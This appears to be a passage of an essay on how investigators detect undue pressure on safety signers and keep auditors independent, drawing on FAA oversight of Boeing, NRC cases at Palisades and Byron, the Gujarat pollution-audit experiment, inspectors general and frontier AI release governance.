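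In a confidential interview, the investigator knows who is speaking and promises not to tell, while in an anonymous survey nobody knows who answered. The investigator can ask for the date, the aircraft and the email only in an interview, so interviews are better for proving a particular act. In a small team, it helps to interview everyone so that colleagues learn nothing from seeing who goes into the room.

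Investigators should be careful not to promise more confidentiality than the law provides. US law forbids an inspector general from naming an agency employee who has complained, unless the employee agrees or disclosure becomes unavoidable during the investigation. This protects the FAA's own staff, but a Boeing employee would have to rely on other laws.

### The people who don't answer

After the 737 MAX crashes, a survey about safety culture went to about 7,000 of the FAA's safety staff, and about a quarter answered. These roughly 1,750 people chose to reply, and those who didn't may have had quite different experiences, so the results could be off by more than the two percentage points or so expected from a random sample of that size.

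If 30% of those who answered had felt pressure from industry, the share among all 7,000 staff could be higher or lower, because pressured staff may have been more eager to answer than their colleagues, or more afraid to.

| Pressured staff, compared with others, were | True share of all staff who felt pressure |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely to answer | 18% |
| Equally likely to answer | 30% |
| Half as likely to answer | 46% |

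The share of signers who felt pressured could be as low as 7.5%, if none of the non-responders did, or as high as 82.5%, if all of them did. Sending the same survey to more people would not narrow this range. It would be better to pick 100 non-responders at random and persuade nearly all of them to answer a few questions, with someone outside the agency handling the replies.

The investigator should also compare survey response rates across offices and visit any office where the rate is unusually low, such as 15% when most offices reach 60%. Staff there may be overworked, or they may think that managers can trace their answers. That may be true even if the survey doesn't ask for names, because job title, site and years of service can together identify a person.

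An expert panel that Congress required after the crashes reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews before reporting on Boeing in February 2024. Interviews can reveal why a survey score is low, and documents can show whether a policy that managers describe exists. But if the same frightened people skipped all seven surveys, agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent sources.

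The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit's management, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide layoffs. Boeing responded that it had taken important steps on safety culture and had more work to do.

### Pay, reassignment and the search for another signer

Personnel records can reveal retaliation that nobody will talk about. The investigator lists everyone who refused to sign or objected in writing, with dates, and checks how their ratings, bonuses, overtime and assignments changed afterwards. The investigator then compares these employees with colleagues who did similar work and raised no objection.

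Suppose 12 reviewers objected to an approval, and managers moved five (42%) of them to other work within six months. Over the same period, managers moved six (10%) of the 60 reviewers who had not objected. If objecting made no difference to who was moved, the chance that five or more of the 11 people moved would be objectors is about 1.5%, by Fisher's exact test.

That would be a good reason to question the managers, but the investigator also needs to rule out innocent explanations. Reviewers probably object more often on the most difficult projects, and managers may reorganise those projects more often too. Managers may also have decided on some transfers before the reviewer objected, so the investigator needs to know when each move was decided as well as when it took effect.

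Documents that connect the objection to the punishment are much stronger evidence than timing. The NRC relied on one in a 2020 case against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs several nuclear plants. An employee had alleged that a manager created a climate in which people were afraid to raise concerns. In March 2018 that manager filed a harassment complaint against the employee that listed the allegation as an act of harassment. WBIR's *TVA fined $606K, two executives reprimanded over actions against former employees* quotes the NRC's conclusion that the document demonstrated the link. Another employee who had raised similar concerns went on paid leave that October and lost their job in January 2019. TVA said its own investigation had reached a different conclusion.

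Managers who want a signature can also take the work to someone else instead of pressuring the person who objects. The clearest sign is that a second signer receives the file soon after the first refuses, then approves it without new evidence. The investigator should ask whether the second signer saw the first one's reasons. If managers kept the refusal from her, she may have signed in good faith, and they would have influenced the approval through their choice of signer.

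Work schedules can help show whether, across many approvals, late aircraft were steered to a signer who rarely refuses any. Suppose she normally handles a quarter of all aircraft. If lateness didn't affect who was assigned, she would get about five of the next 20 late aircraft on average, and 12 or more less than once in 1,000 times. A count that high may also mean she is the most experienced person on the team, so the investigator would want to know who assigned the work and what reason they gave at the time.

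### What happened to 34 complaints

Signers also need a way to report pressure without going through the managers who applied it. Boeing investigates such allegations itself and sends its conclusions to the FAA to accept or reject. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the DOT Office of Inspector General examined how the FAA had handled 34 of these allegations.

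Its figure of 15 out of 34 counts the allegations that the FAA had left unresolved for more than a year, including two that had been open for more than two years. It is not a rate of proven pressure, because the auditors measured how long the cases took and did not say how many allegations were true.

The FAA had closed 14 of the 34, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. The 335-day average understates the usual wait because it excludes the slow cases still open. After waits this long, witnesses have forgotten details, some have changed jobs, and routine deletion may have removed their messages. Colleagues who know about a complaint also notice that nothing has come of it.

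Both organisations caused delays. Until June 2023, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. After updating its procedures, Boeing reported allegations within seven days, but it kept leaving out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's conclusions, so FAA staff had to write and ask for them. In September 2023, the FAA added a second layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which lengthened its own timetable from 30 days to 75.

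FAA managers who needed to know about the allegations of pressure also did not hear about them. The FAA had taken back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each new aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, some of its managers asked to return this responsibility to Boeing. They did not know that colleagues were still investigating the allegations, although a reorganisation that March had put both groups under the same branch.

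FAA managers considered the final inspection the stage when signers were most likely to face pressure. Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate issued after this inspection, and it used to be able to present an aircraft at any time, even if the signer had too little time to inspect it properly. When the FAA took over the inspections, it made Boeing schedule them in advance. An investigator could check whether signers were rushed by comparing the time each aircraft arrived for inspection with the time of the signature, especially near the end of a quarter.

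The official who drafted the August 2023 request said that aircraft quality had steadily improved. But when the auditors analysed the same 737 inspection data, they found that the average number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Stricter inspectors could account for some of the rise. The FAA could not produce any written criteria for returning the authority. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024.

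The FAA agreed with all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. These included setting measurable criteria for returning authority, with input from the team that oversees the unit, and requiring Boeing to report allegations in enough detail.

### The fine and the return of authority

On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a member of the unit had already found that a 737 MAX fell short of the standards, but a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed for a signature anyway, to keep deliveries on time.

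This is close to a textbook case of undue pressure whether or not the member signed. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether they did. Such cases are far easier to prove when a signer records a refusal before anyone argues with it.

The size of the fine indicates little about how seriously the FAA took the pressure, because the fine also covered hundreds of quality violations at two factories, actions connected with the Alaska Airlines blowout, and two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing had presented for certificates. Boeing said at the time that it regretted the blowout and was working to strengthen its safety culture. It paid the full amount in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate inquiry into Boeing,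 had called the fine inadequate because the company could absorb it as a cost of doing business.

In the month it proposed the fine, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some certificates. The company and the agency took alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data showed similar production quality findings in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20.

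Alternating weeks is a sensible test, and the result is some evidence against widespread pressure. If managers had been pushing Boeing's signers to overlook defects, those signers should have recorded fewer defects than the FAA's inspectors did. But everyone knew about the comparison, so managers had good reason not to apply pressure while it lasted. Boeing could also have delayed a troublesome aircraft so that it was signed in a particular week, though nothing published suggests that it did. The FAA could keep testing by issuing the certificates itself for a few randomly chosen weeks each year, with little notice.

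In November 2026 the transportation department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the office cited the Alaska Airlines blowout and recent reports of shortcomings. The auditors could ask for the criteria the FAA applied in July and the outcomes of the 20 allegations still open in 2024.

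The auditors may also want to look at who loses their job, because the expert panel had identified layoff rankings as a remaining way to retaliate. Boeing was planning layoffs at the time, and union representatives said the company would not rule out exceeding its 5% target, according to Australian Aviation's *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe* (2026). There is no evidence that Boeing is using the cuts against signers who object, but the auditors could check by comparing the rankings of members who had refused to sign with those of members who had not.

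### Two departments at Palisades

Pressure can be severe in one department and barely affect the average across an organisation. Palisades, a nuclear plant in Michigan, shut in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, is trying to restart it. The NRC, which had found no violations, wrote to Holtec on October 13, 2026 that most staff felt free to raise safety concerns. However, NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) also identified two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, with a "chilled work environment", meaning that a group of employees is reluctant to report concerns.

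Those departments are small but important, because their staff check the plant's parts and work. The NRC thought other safeguards, including independent verification, were enough to keep the plant safe and that the problem would not affect the restart. Holtec said it was acting on the findings. Arnie Gundersen, an engineer who advises a group opposed to the restart, told The National that more than half the people in the two departments thought managers would fire them for raising concerns.

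A site-wide survey could easily have missed this. Imagine a plant where 50 of the 1,000 staff work in the two departments. If 60% of those 50 and 5% of everyone else are afraid to speak up, the site average is about 8%, which most managers would be happy with. A random sample of 100 people would include only about five from the two departments. Investigators should therefore interview everyone in the groups that check or sign for safety, and report their results separately. They should not report very small groups separately, because a figure for a team of four can expose the person who complained.

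The NRC found that the plant's records of problems and its employee concerns programme had given managers opportunities to notice the warning signs. It asked Holtec to have an independent organisation assess the site and interview enough people, from enough parts of it, to support meaningful conclusions. Under Holtec's plan, site staff will not choose the interviewees, sit in on interviews or change the findings, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026). The assessment team is due to hold interviews in December 2026 and report in January.

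Holtec has also put up posters and held meetings to encourage people to speak up. These may help, but the plant's history under its previous owner suggests that staff can hear such messages and still be afraid. A review described by Michigan Public (2012) found that most employees believed management said it would not tolerate retaliation, but it also found a widespread perception of fear and punishment. A survey that asked only whether staff knew the policy would therefore have given the plant a good score.

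Later findings at Palisades show two other ways to misread the evidence. Michigan Public (2014) reported that 29 security officers had told the NRC they feared retaliation, but the plant would not disclose how many officers it had, so outsiders could not tell whether 29 was most of the force or a small part of it. Michigan Public's *Regulators find former Palisades employee did not face discrimination after raising concerns* (2015) reported that the NRC had rejected one former officer's claim of retaliation while it was still examining the wider climate. The outcome of one case doesn't show what conditions are like for everyone else, because staff may be frightened even if the organisation did nothing wrong in that case, and an otherwise healthy department may still punish one person.

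### When few people complain

The number of complaints an office receives is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Ten complaints could come from 20 incidents if staff report half of them, or from 200 if they report one in 20. An investigator can't tell from the count alone whether incidents were rare or staff were afraid to report them, and so needs evidence that doesn't depend on people's willingness to complain.

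| Evidence | If there is little pressure | If people are afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Few report pressure | Many report pressure that they never raised formally |
| Minor safety concerns | Staff raise plenty, often with their own manager | Staff raise few of any kind, or send them anonymously to outsiders |
| Refusals to sign | They continue when a deadline is near | They dry up when a deadline is near |
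| People who complained before | Their careers look like their colleagues' | They moved, left or stopped being promoted |
| A new channel outside the company | It brings in few old incidents | It brings in many old incidents |

No single row is decisive. For example, refusals may fall before a deadline because the operator fixed the defects, and people who left on bad terms may exaggerate. Frightened staff may also not believe that the survey in the first row is anonymous.

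In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method for asking people sensitive questions. In one later version, each person privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Have you ever signed for something you thought was noncompliant?" Anyone who rolls a one must answer yes, anyone who rolls a six must answer no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A yes is therefore not a definite admission, because the die may have required it.

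The investigator can still estimate the share of people whose truthful answer is yes. One sixth of people answer yes because of the die, and two thirds answer truthfully. If 30% say yes overall, the true share is (30% − 16.7%) ÷ ⅔, or 20%. Using the die widens the margin of error, which with 400 people is about seven percentage points, compared with four if everyone had answered directly and honestly. Some people also distrust the procedure and answer no whatever they roll, which makes the estimate too low.

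Complaints can also rise because people trust the reporting system more. If Boeing's signers report more pressure in the year after July 2026, that may be the reason, or managers may be pressuring them more now that they sign the final certificates again. The FAA could begin to tell which explanation is right by checking when the reported incidents happened and repeating an anonymous survey. More reports of old incidents, with no rise in the pressure reported in the survey, would suggest that people had become more willing to speak.

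## Keeping the checker independent of the operator

The NRC left Holtec to arrange the independent assessment of Palisades, and assessors who hope for more work from the company might soften their findings without anyone asking them to. An investigator who relies on somebody else's check therefore needs to know what power the operator had over the checker.

| What the operator controls | How this can weaken the check | What to ask for |
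|---|---|---|
| The choice of checker | It hires one with a reputation for leniency | The firms it considered, and any it dropped after a bad report |
| The fee | The checker avoids findings that could cost it the next contract | The share of the checker's income that comes from the operator |
| Access | It supplies documents late or not at all | The checker's requests, with dates and refusals |
| The report | It negotiates the wording | Every draft, with the operator's comments |
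| Future jobs | The checker's staff want to work for it later | Moves between the two organisations, in both directions |

None of this requires a bribe. The contract between the operator and the checker covers several of these points, so it is a good document to request first.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*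 that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The researchers ran an experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants in each region, 233 in all, to a new system and left the other 240 on the old one.

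The new system made several changes at once. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically 10 days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

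Each visit had a one-in-five chance of a repeat check. If the checks were independent, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits had an 89% chance of a repeat check on at least one of them.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants on the old system, to compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems. For airborne particles, auditors on the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors on the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that rate by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

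Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants on the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants on the old system also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

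The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant on the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they think the changes depend on one another. If auditors' work was rechecked but they weren't randomly assigned, they would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. Randomly assigned auditors would still skip measurements if the fee was too low to cover the work. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

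More checking may also achieve little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a second experiment, in which recently retired staff of the regulator raised inspections at some plants from roughly two a year to four. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant drop in pollution. The researchers think this is because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

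### Checking a judgement

The repeat checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and by the same methods, so a consistent gap between their readings meant the auditors' reports were wrong. Safety approvals depend much more on judgement. Two honest engineers can read the same file and disagree about whether a reactor's backup cooling is good enough, so one differing opinion is weak evidence that the first engineer was biased.

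The direction of many disagreements is more informative. Suppose a second panel reviews 100 files without knowing the auditor's conclusions. The auditor approved 90 and the panel approves 70. The auditor approved 25 files that the panel would have refused, and refused five that the panel would have approved. If both applied the same standard, the 30 disagreements should split about evenly, and the auditor would be the more lenient one in 25 or more of them by chance only about once in 6,000 times.

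The panel may just be stricter, perhaps because it never has to face an unhappy client. The investigator can test this by giving the panel files from auditors whom the operator did not choose. If the panel disagrees with those auditors just as often and in the same direction, the operator's choice of auditor probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

But few operators produce 100 comparable files. If there are only three disagreements, the auditor would be the lenient one in all three by chance one time in eight. A new reactor design or AI model may have only one file. In these cases, the investigator has to look at how the auditor worked, including which questions they raised, which they dropped and whether their draft conclusions changed after the operator read them.

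Paying auditors for accuracy is also harder. It may take decades to learn whether a judgement about a reactor was right, and auditors paid for agreeing with a second panel would learn to guess what the panel wanted. Sincere bias is a greater danger too. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. An auditor may come to see a client's evidence as "adequate" without noticing that their judgement has changed, whereas they would know if they had invented a water reading.

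### The law that protects inspectors general

Inspectors general avoid many of these problems because the operator neither hires nor pays them. However, they are part of the agency whose approval they may have to investigate, and the president can dismiss those at the largest agencies.

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives federal inspectors general several protections. At the larger agencies, the president must choose them for their integrity and ability, without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm them. Agency heads generally can't stop an audit or investigation, though a few, including the defense secretary and the attorney general, can on grounds such as national security. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem can write a letter that the agency's head must pass to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general can also tell Congress if a proposed budget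 would seriously hamper their work. A president who wants to remove one must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to that person.

President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office in January 2025, according to KJZZ's *Project 2025 co-author considered as top Interior Department watchdog* (2026). They included the heads of the offices that had examined accelerated drug approvals and the complaints of pressure at Boeing. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals were illegal because the president had not given Congress the required notice or reasons. She refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. On that reading, the law can delay a dismissal and require the president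 to explain it, but it can't keep an inspector general in office against the president's wishes.

The checker's funding is another weak point. FedScoop reported that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general by 24.2%, compared with 8.1% for the agency as a whole. Even if a smaller regulator needs less oversight, that would justify only a roughly proportional cut, not one three times as large. The NRC is also issuing approvals faster with fewer experienced staff, which gives the inspector general more to examine. The proposal contains no evidence that anyone wanted to protect a particular approval, but an office that lost a quarter of its funding might well drop its slowest investigations, such as those that reconstruct undocumented decisions.

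### The Byron pipe report

An inspector general's office can also weaken its own report. On October 19, 2007, a worker at the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois was cleaning rust off a large pipe when his wire brush went through the metal. The pipe carried water for cooling emergency equipment, and the accident shut both reactors for 12 days. The pipe's walls had originally been three eighths of an inch thick, but over three tests the plant's engineers had lowered the minimum thickness they would accept to three hundredths of an inch.

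George Mulley, then the chief investigator for the NRC's inspector general, spent more than a year investigating why the agency's inspectors had missed the problem. He retired in 2008, then consulted for the office for two years. In 2011 he told ProPublica that his report had described lapses by a series of NRC inspectors over six years and weaknesses in how the agency monitored corrosion. He said the office rewrote it to put much of the blame on the plant's owner, Exelon. The office also kept the report from the public and did not send it to Congress, though it normally would have. A reporter got it only through a freedom of information request.

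Joseph McMillan, who ran the office's investigations, acknowledged disagreements over Byron but said, "I stand by the work we have done." Mulley and another former employee also said the office had dropped an inquiry into whether the NRC used an outdated method to predict the damage from an aircraft crash. McMillan replied that the office had completed the inquiry and properly closed it without a report.

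If Mulley is right, the pressure probably didn't come from the operator, because the rewritten report was harder on Exelon than his draft. The change helped the NRC, the agency the office investigates. But managers also rewrite reports because the evidence is weak, and Mulley was defending his own work. To judge which explanation is right, an outsider would compare his draft with the final version and ask what new evidence, or what flaw in his evidence, led the office to shift blame toward Exelon. Anyone who relies on an inspector general's report can also ask for its drafts and for a list of related cases that the office closed without a report.

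### A clearance from an office under suspicion

In August 2026 a Democratic congressman disclosed that Dennis Kirk had joined the Interior Department's inspector general's office, which declined to confirm it (Stevenson, *Interior adds Project 2025 author to inspector general's office*, 2026). Kirk had worked in the first Trump administration and co-written a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for reshaping the government. The White House nominated him to run the office the same week (Stevenson, *White House nominates Project 2025 figure to be Interior watchdog*, 2026). At his Senate hearing in November, Kirk promised "absolutely independent oversight", and the committee's chairman called him well qualified, KJZZ reported. Late that month, opponents including the campaign group PEER (2026) were still urging the Senate to reject him.

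Mark Greenblatt, who ran the office until his dismissal in January 2025, thinks whistleblowers will stop coming forward. In The New Republic's *Trump Sneaks Far-Right Goon Into Job Overseeing Reflecting Pool Probe*, he asks who would risk a career by complaining about the administration to an inspector general aligned with it. Losing whistleblowers is especially damaging when few records exist, because witnesses may be the only source of evidence.

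In September 2026 the Interior Department's watchdog office cleared a department official over agency work involving his former employer in the oil industry. Newhouse (2026), in *Interior watchdog clears official over agency work*, reported that the office was under scrutiny but that its former leader thought the outcome "seems legitimate". So an office can reach a sound finding even when people have good reason to doubt its independence, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

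Similarly, Greenblatt writes in the Daily Beast opinion piece *Is This Trump's Latest Attempt to Cover Up His Reflecting Pool Debacle?* that a finding that clears an official is credible only if people trust the office that made it. His office had found that the evidence did not support the claim that police cleared protesters from Lafayette Park in June 2020 so that President Trump could walk across it.

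Some invented figures show how much trust matters. Suppose that 30% of the officials an office investigates have broken the rules.

| | Independent office | Office that protects officials |
|---|---|---|
| Clears officials who broke the rules | 20% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Clears officials who did not | 90% of the time | 99% of the time |
| Chance an official broke the rules, once cleared | 9% | 26% |
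| Chance an official broke the rules, after an adverse finding | 77% | 90% |

A clearance from the protective office hardly changes the original 30%. An adverse finding from that office is more convincing than one from the independent office, because the protective office would rarely criticise an official without strong evidence.

The Labor Department's inspector general, a former Republican congressman, found in September 2026 that Lori Chavez-DeRemer, President Trump's former labor secretary, had violated the department's harassment policy, according to NPR's *4 things investigators learned about the dysfunction at Trump's Labor Department* (2026). His office had interviewed 53 current and former employees. Chavez-DeRemer's lawyer pointed out that the report did not find that she had broken any law. She had resigned in April, a day before investigators were due to interview her, so the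 office may have had less reason to protect her by the time it published the report.

An office that clears someone can publish its evidence so that a sceptical reader can judge the work without trusting the person in charge. It can list the documents it read and the people it interviewed, and name who inside the office approved the conclusion.

### Who pays the AI auditor

Frontier AI companies mostly decide whether to admit outside assessors and on what terms, though six have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters. Assessors are funded by a mixture of charitable money and payments from the companies (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). The paper recommends that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but it accepts that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still want the next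 contract. Charitable funding doesn't solve the problem either, because an assessor that takes no money from a company still needs its goodwill to test the next model.

An appendix to the paper lists other ways to pay auditors, each of which could leave some pressure in place.

| Who would pay | Why it might help | How pressure could return |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | A policy that caps payouts gives them little reason to study disasters beyond the cap |
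| A pool run by a regulator | The company does not control the fee | Politicians can lean on the regulator or cut the pool |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work | They suffer when a model fails | Each may wait for the others to pay |
| A levy on AI companies | Each pays whatever the auditor finds | The companies may gain control of the body that spends the money |

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these, alone or combined, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to a central pool, but only when combined with random assignment and repeat checks. A pool that let each AI company choose its own auditor would still give auditors a reason to be lenient.

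Readers weighing the case for insurers should know that the funders of Brundage's own institute, AVERI, include a specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Two of the paper's authors also work for that company. Brundage said AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself. The argument about insurers' incentives may well be right, and both ties are public, as the paper recommends for auditors' ties.

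Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client are hard to apply in frontier AI because the industry is so small. In other fields, an auditor's independence is often considered in doubt once one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI companies, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and ten to keep to 10%. There may not be that many frontier companies willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. They also want auditing and consulting kept strictly separate, so that other work should not include consulting for the companies the auditors audit.

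The paper also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues, and an auditor hoping for a job may favour a future employer, as the patent examiners did. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not directly hold shares in a company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Some former employees can't sell their shares quickly because the company is still private. Public registers of auditors' financial ties would let outsiders see who is affected.

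### A body that audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit body to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. The government would approve the body's standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors re-examine a selection of accounting firms' audits, much as the engineering colleges rechecked readings in Gujarat.

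Auditors can compromise such a body too. The accounting firm KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on staff training exams. An AI equivalent would therefore need its own cooling-off periods. It should also randomly choose which audits to inspect, as late as possible, and require auditors to lock their working papers once they sign.

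The body would need protection from politicians as well as from auditors. The recent history of inspectors general suggests that a notice period does little to provide it. Fixed terms and income that doesn't depend on a yearly budget would probably help more, though a legislature can change those too.

### Experts with ties to the companies

Strict independence rules could leave almost nobody to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full time, and they acknowledge that many experts hold shares in AI companies. Kahn adds that people with the right mix of technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. An auditor with no ties to the industry may not know enough to notice what a company has left out.

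Brundage proposes mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. The paper would also let recent company employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor without such ties. This reduces the conflict of interest, but the lead auditor may still have to accept the specialist's word on the point that decides the audit. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings. It would also help to have a second specialist, with ties to a rival company, answer the same question separately. Their biases might then differ, although both may want the industry as a whole to look safe.

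The shortage of independent specialists matters less for finding out whether someone pressured the signer. Redoing a company's safety tests requires people who understand frontier models, but comparing drafts, tracing messages and interviewing frightened employees requires only ordinary investigative skills. The inspector general who led the NRC's watchdog during the Davis-Besse and Byron investigations had spent nearly three decades in the Secret Service. In the aircraft crash inquiry, Mulley's team asked outside experts about the NRC's method. Mulley said the aim was to show that a serious dispute existed, not to prove the agency's experts wrong. An AI auditor could similarly use conflicted specialists as named witnesses, with their opinions on the record, and leave the finding about pressure to people who have never worked for an AI company and don't expect to.

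## How AI companies approve a release and what record remains

An auditor looking into an AI release first needs to find out who could have stopped it. Frontier AI companies describe this in safety frameworks, which set out how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they do when they find one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both give the job titles of the people who decide. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 are less specific about who decides. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's September 2026 update added monitored tiers below some of its red lines. An auditor should therefore ask for the version in force on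 the day of the release.

### Who recommends, decides and overrules

At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each model the framework covers. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs its policy, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
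| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report and collect comments on it | Teams that prepare a safety case | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unspecified "corporate governance function" | An unnamed leadership team |
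| Who can overrule | The board | Not stated for most decisions; the board and the Trust must approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Not stated | Not stated |
| What staff must write down | Test results, safeguards, and the group's decision and reasoning | The Risk Report, the comments and the decision | The safety case | A risk assessment |
| Internal use | Some powerful agents | Models that add significant new risks | Large-scale use, above certain danger thresholds | No separate approval; limits on who can use high-risk models |

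OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's reasoning, but doesn't as clearly promise to document the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the group's advice. It does publish its reasoning for major releases. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Neither framework requires a list of who disagreed. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the advisory group, so that the group can't block a release by stalling. A file with no recommendation might therefore comply with the framework.

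Anthropic's approval file should contain more dissent, because comments on a Risk Report go to the two people who decide and then to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so an investigator has many potential witnesses. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model, and one report can cover several models. An auditor checking a single release would therefore need the record of that launch decision.

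About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether the decisions were sound. An organization can follow every step and still leave an objection unanswered, as the FAA did in the dispute over the 737 MAX engines.

Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish their concerns, except for confidential details. The terms were stricter when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. They also wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing, that its comments led only to minor changes, and that they expected different terms in future.

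### One executive for the launch date and the safety decision

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is responsible for the business and also makes or shares the final safety decision. OpenAI's chief executive, or the person he designates, appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed only by the same leadership, so a member who wants to stay has some reason not to oppose that leadership. Under the framework, the group is also meant to make its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible.

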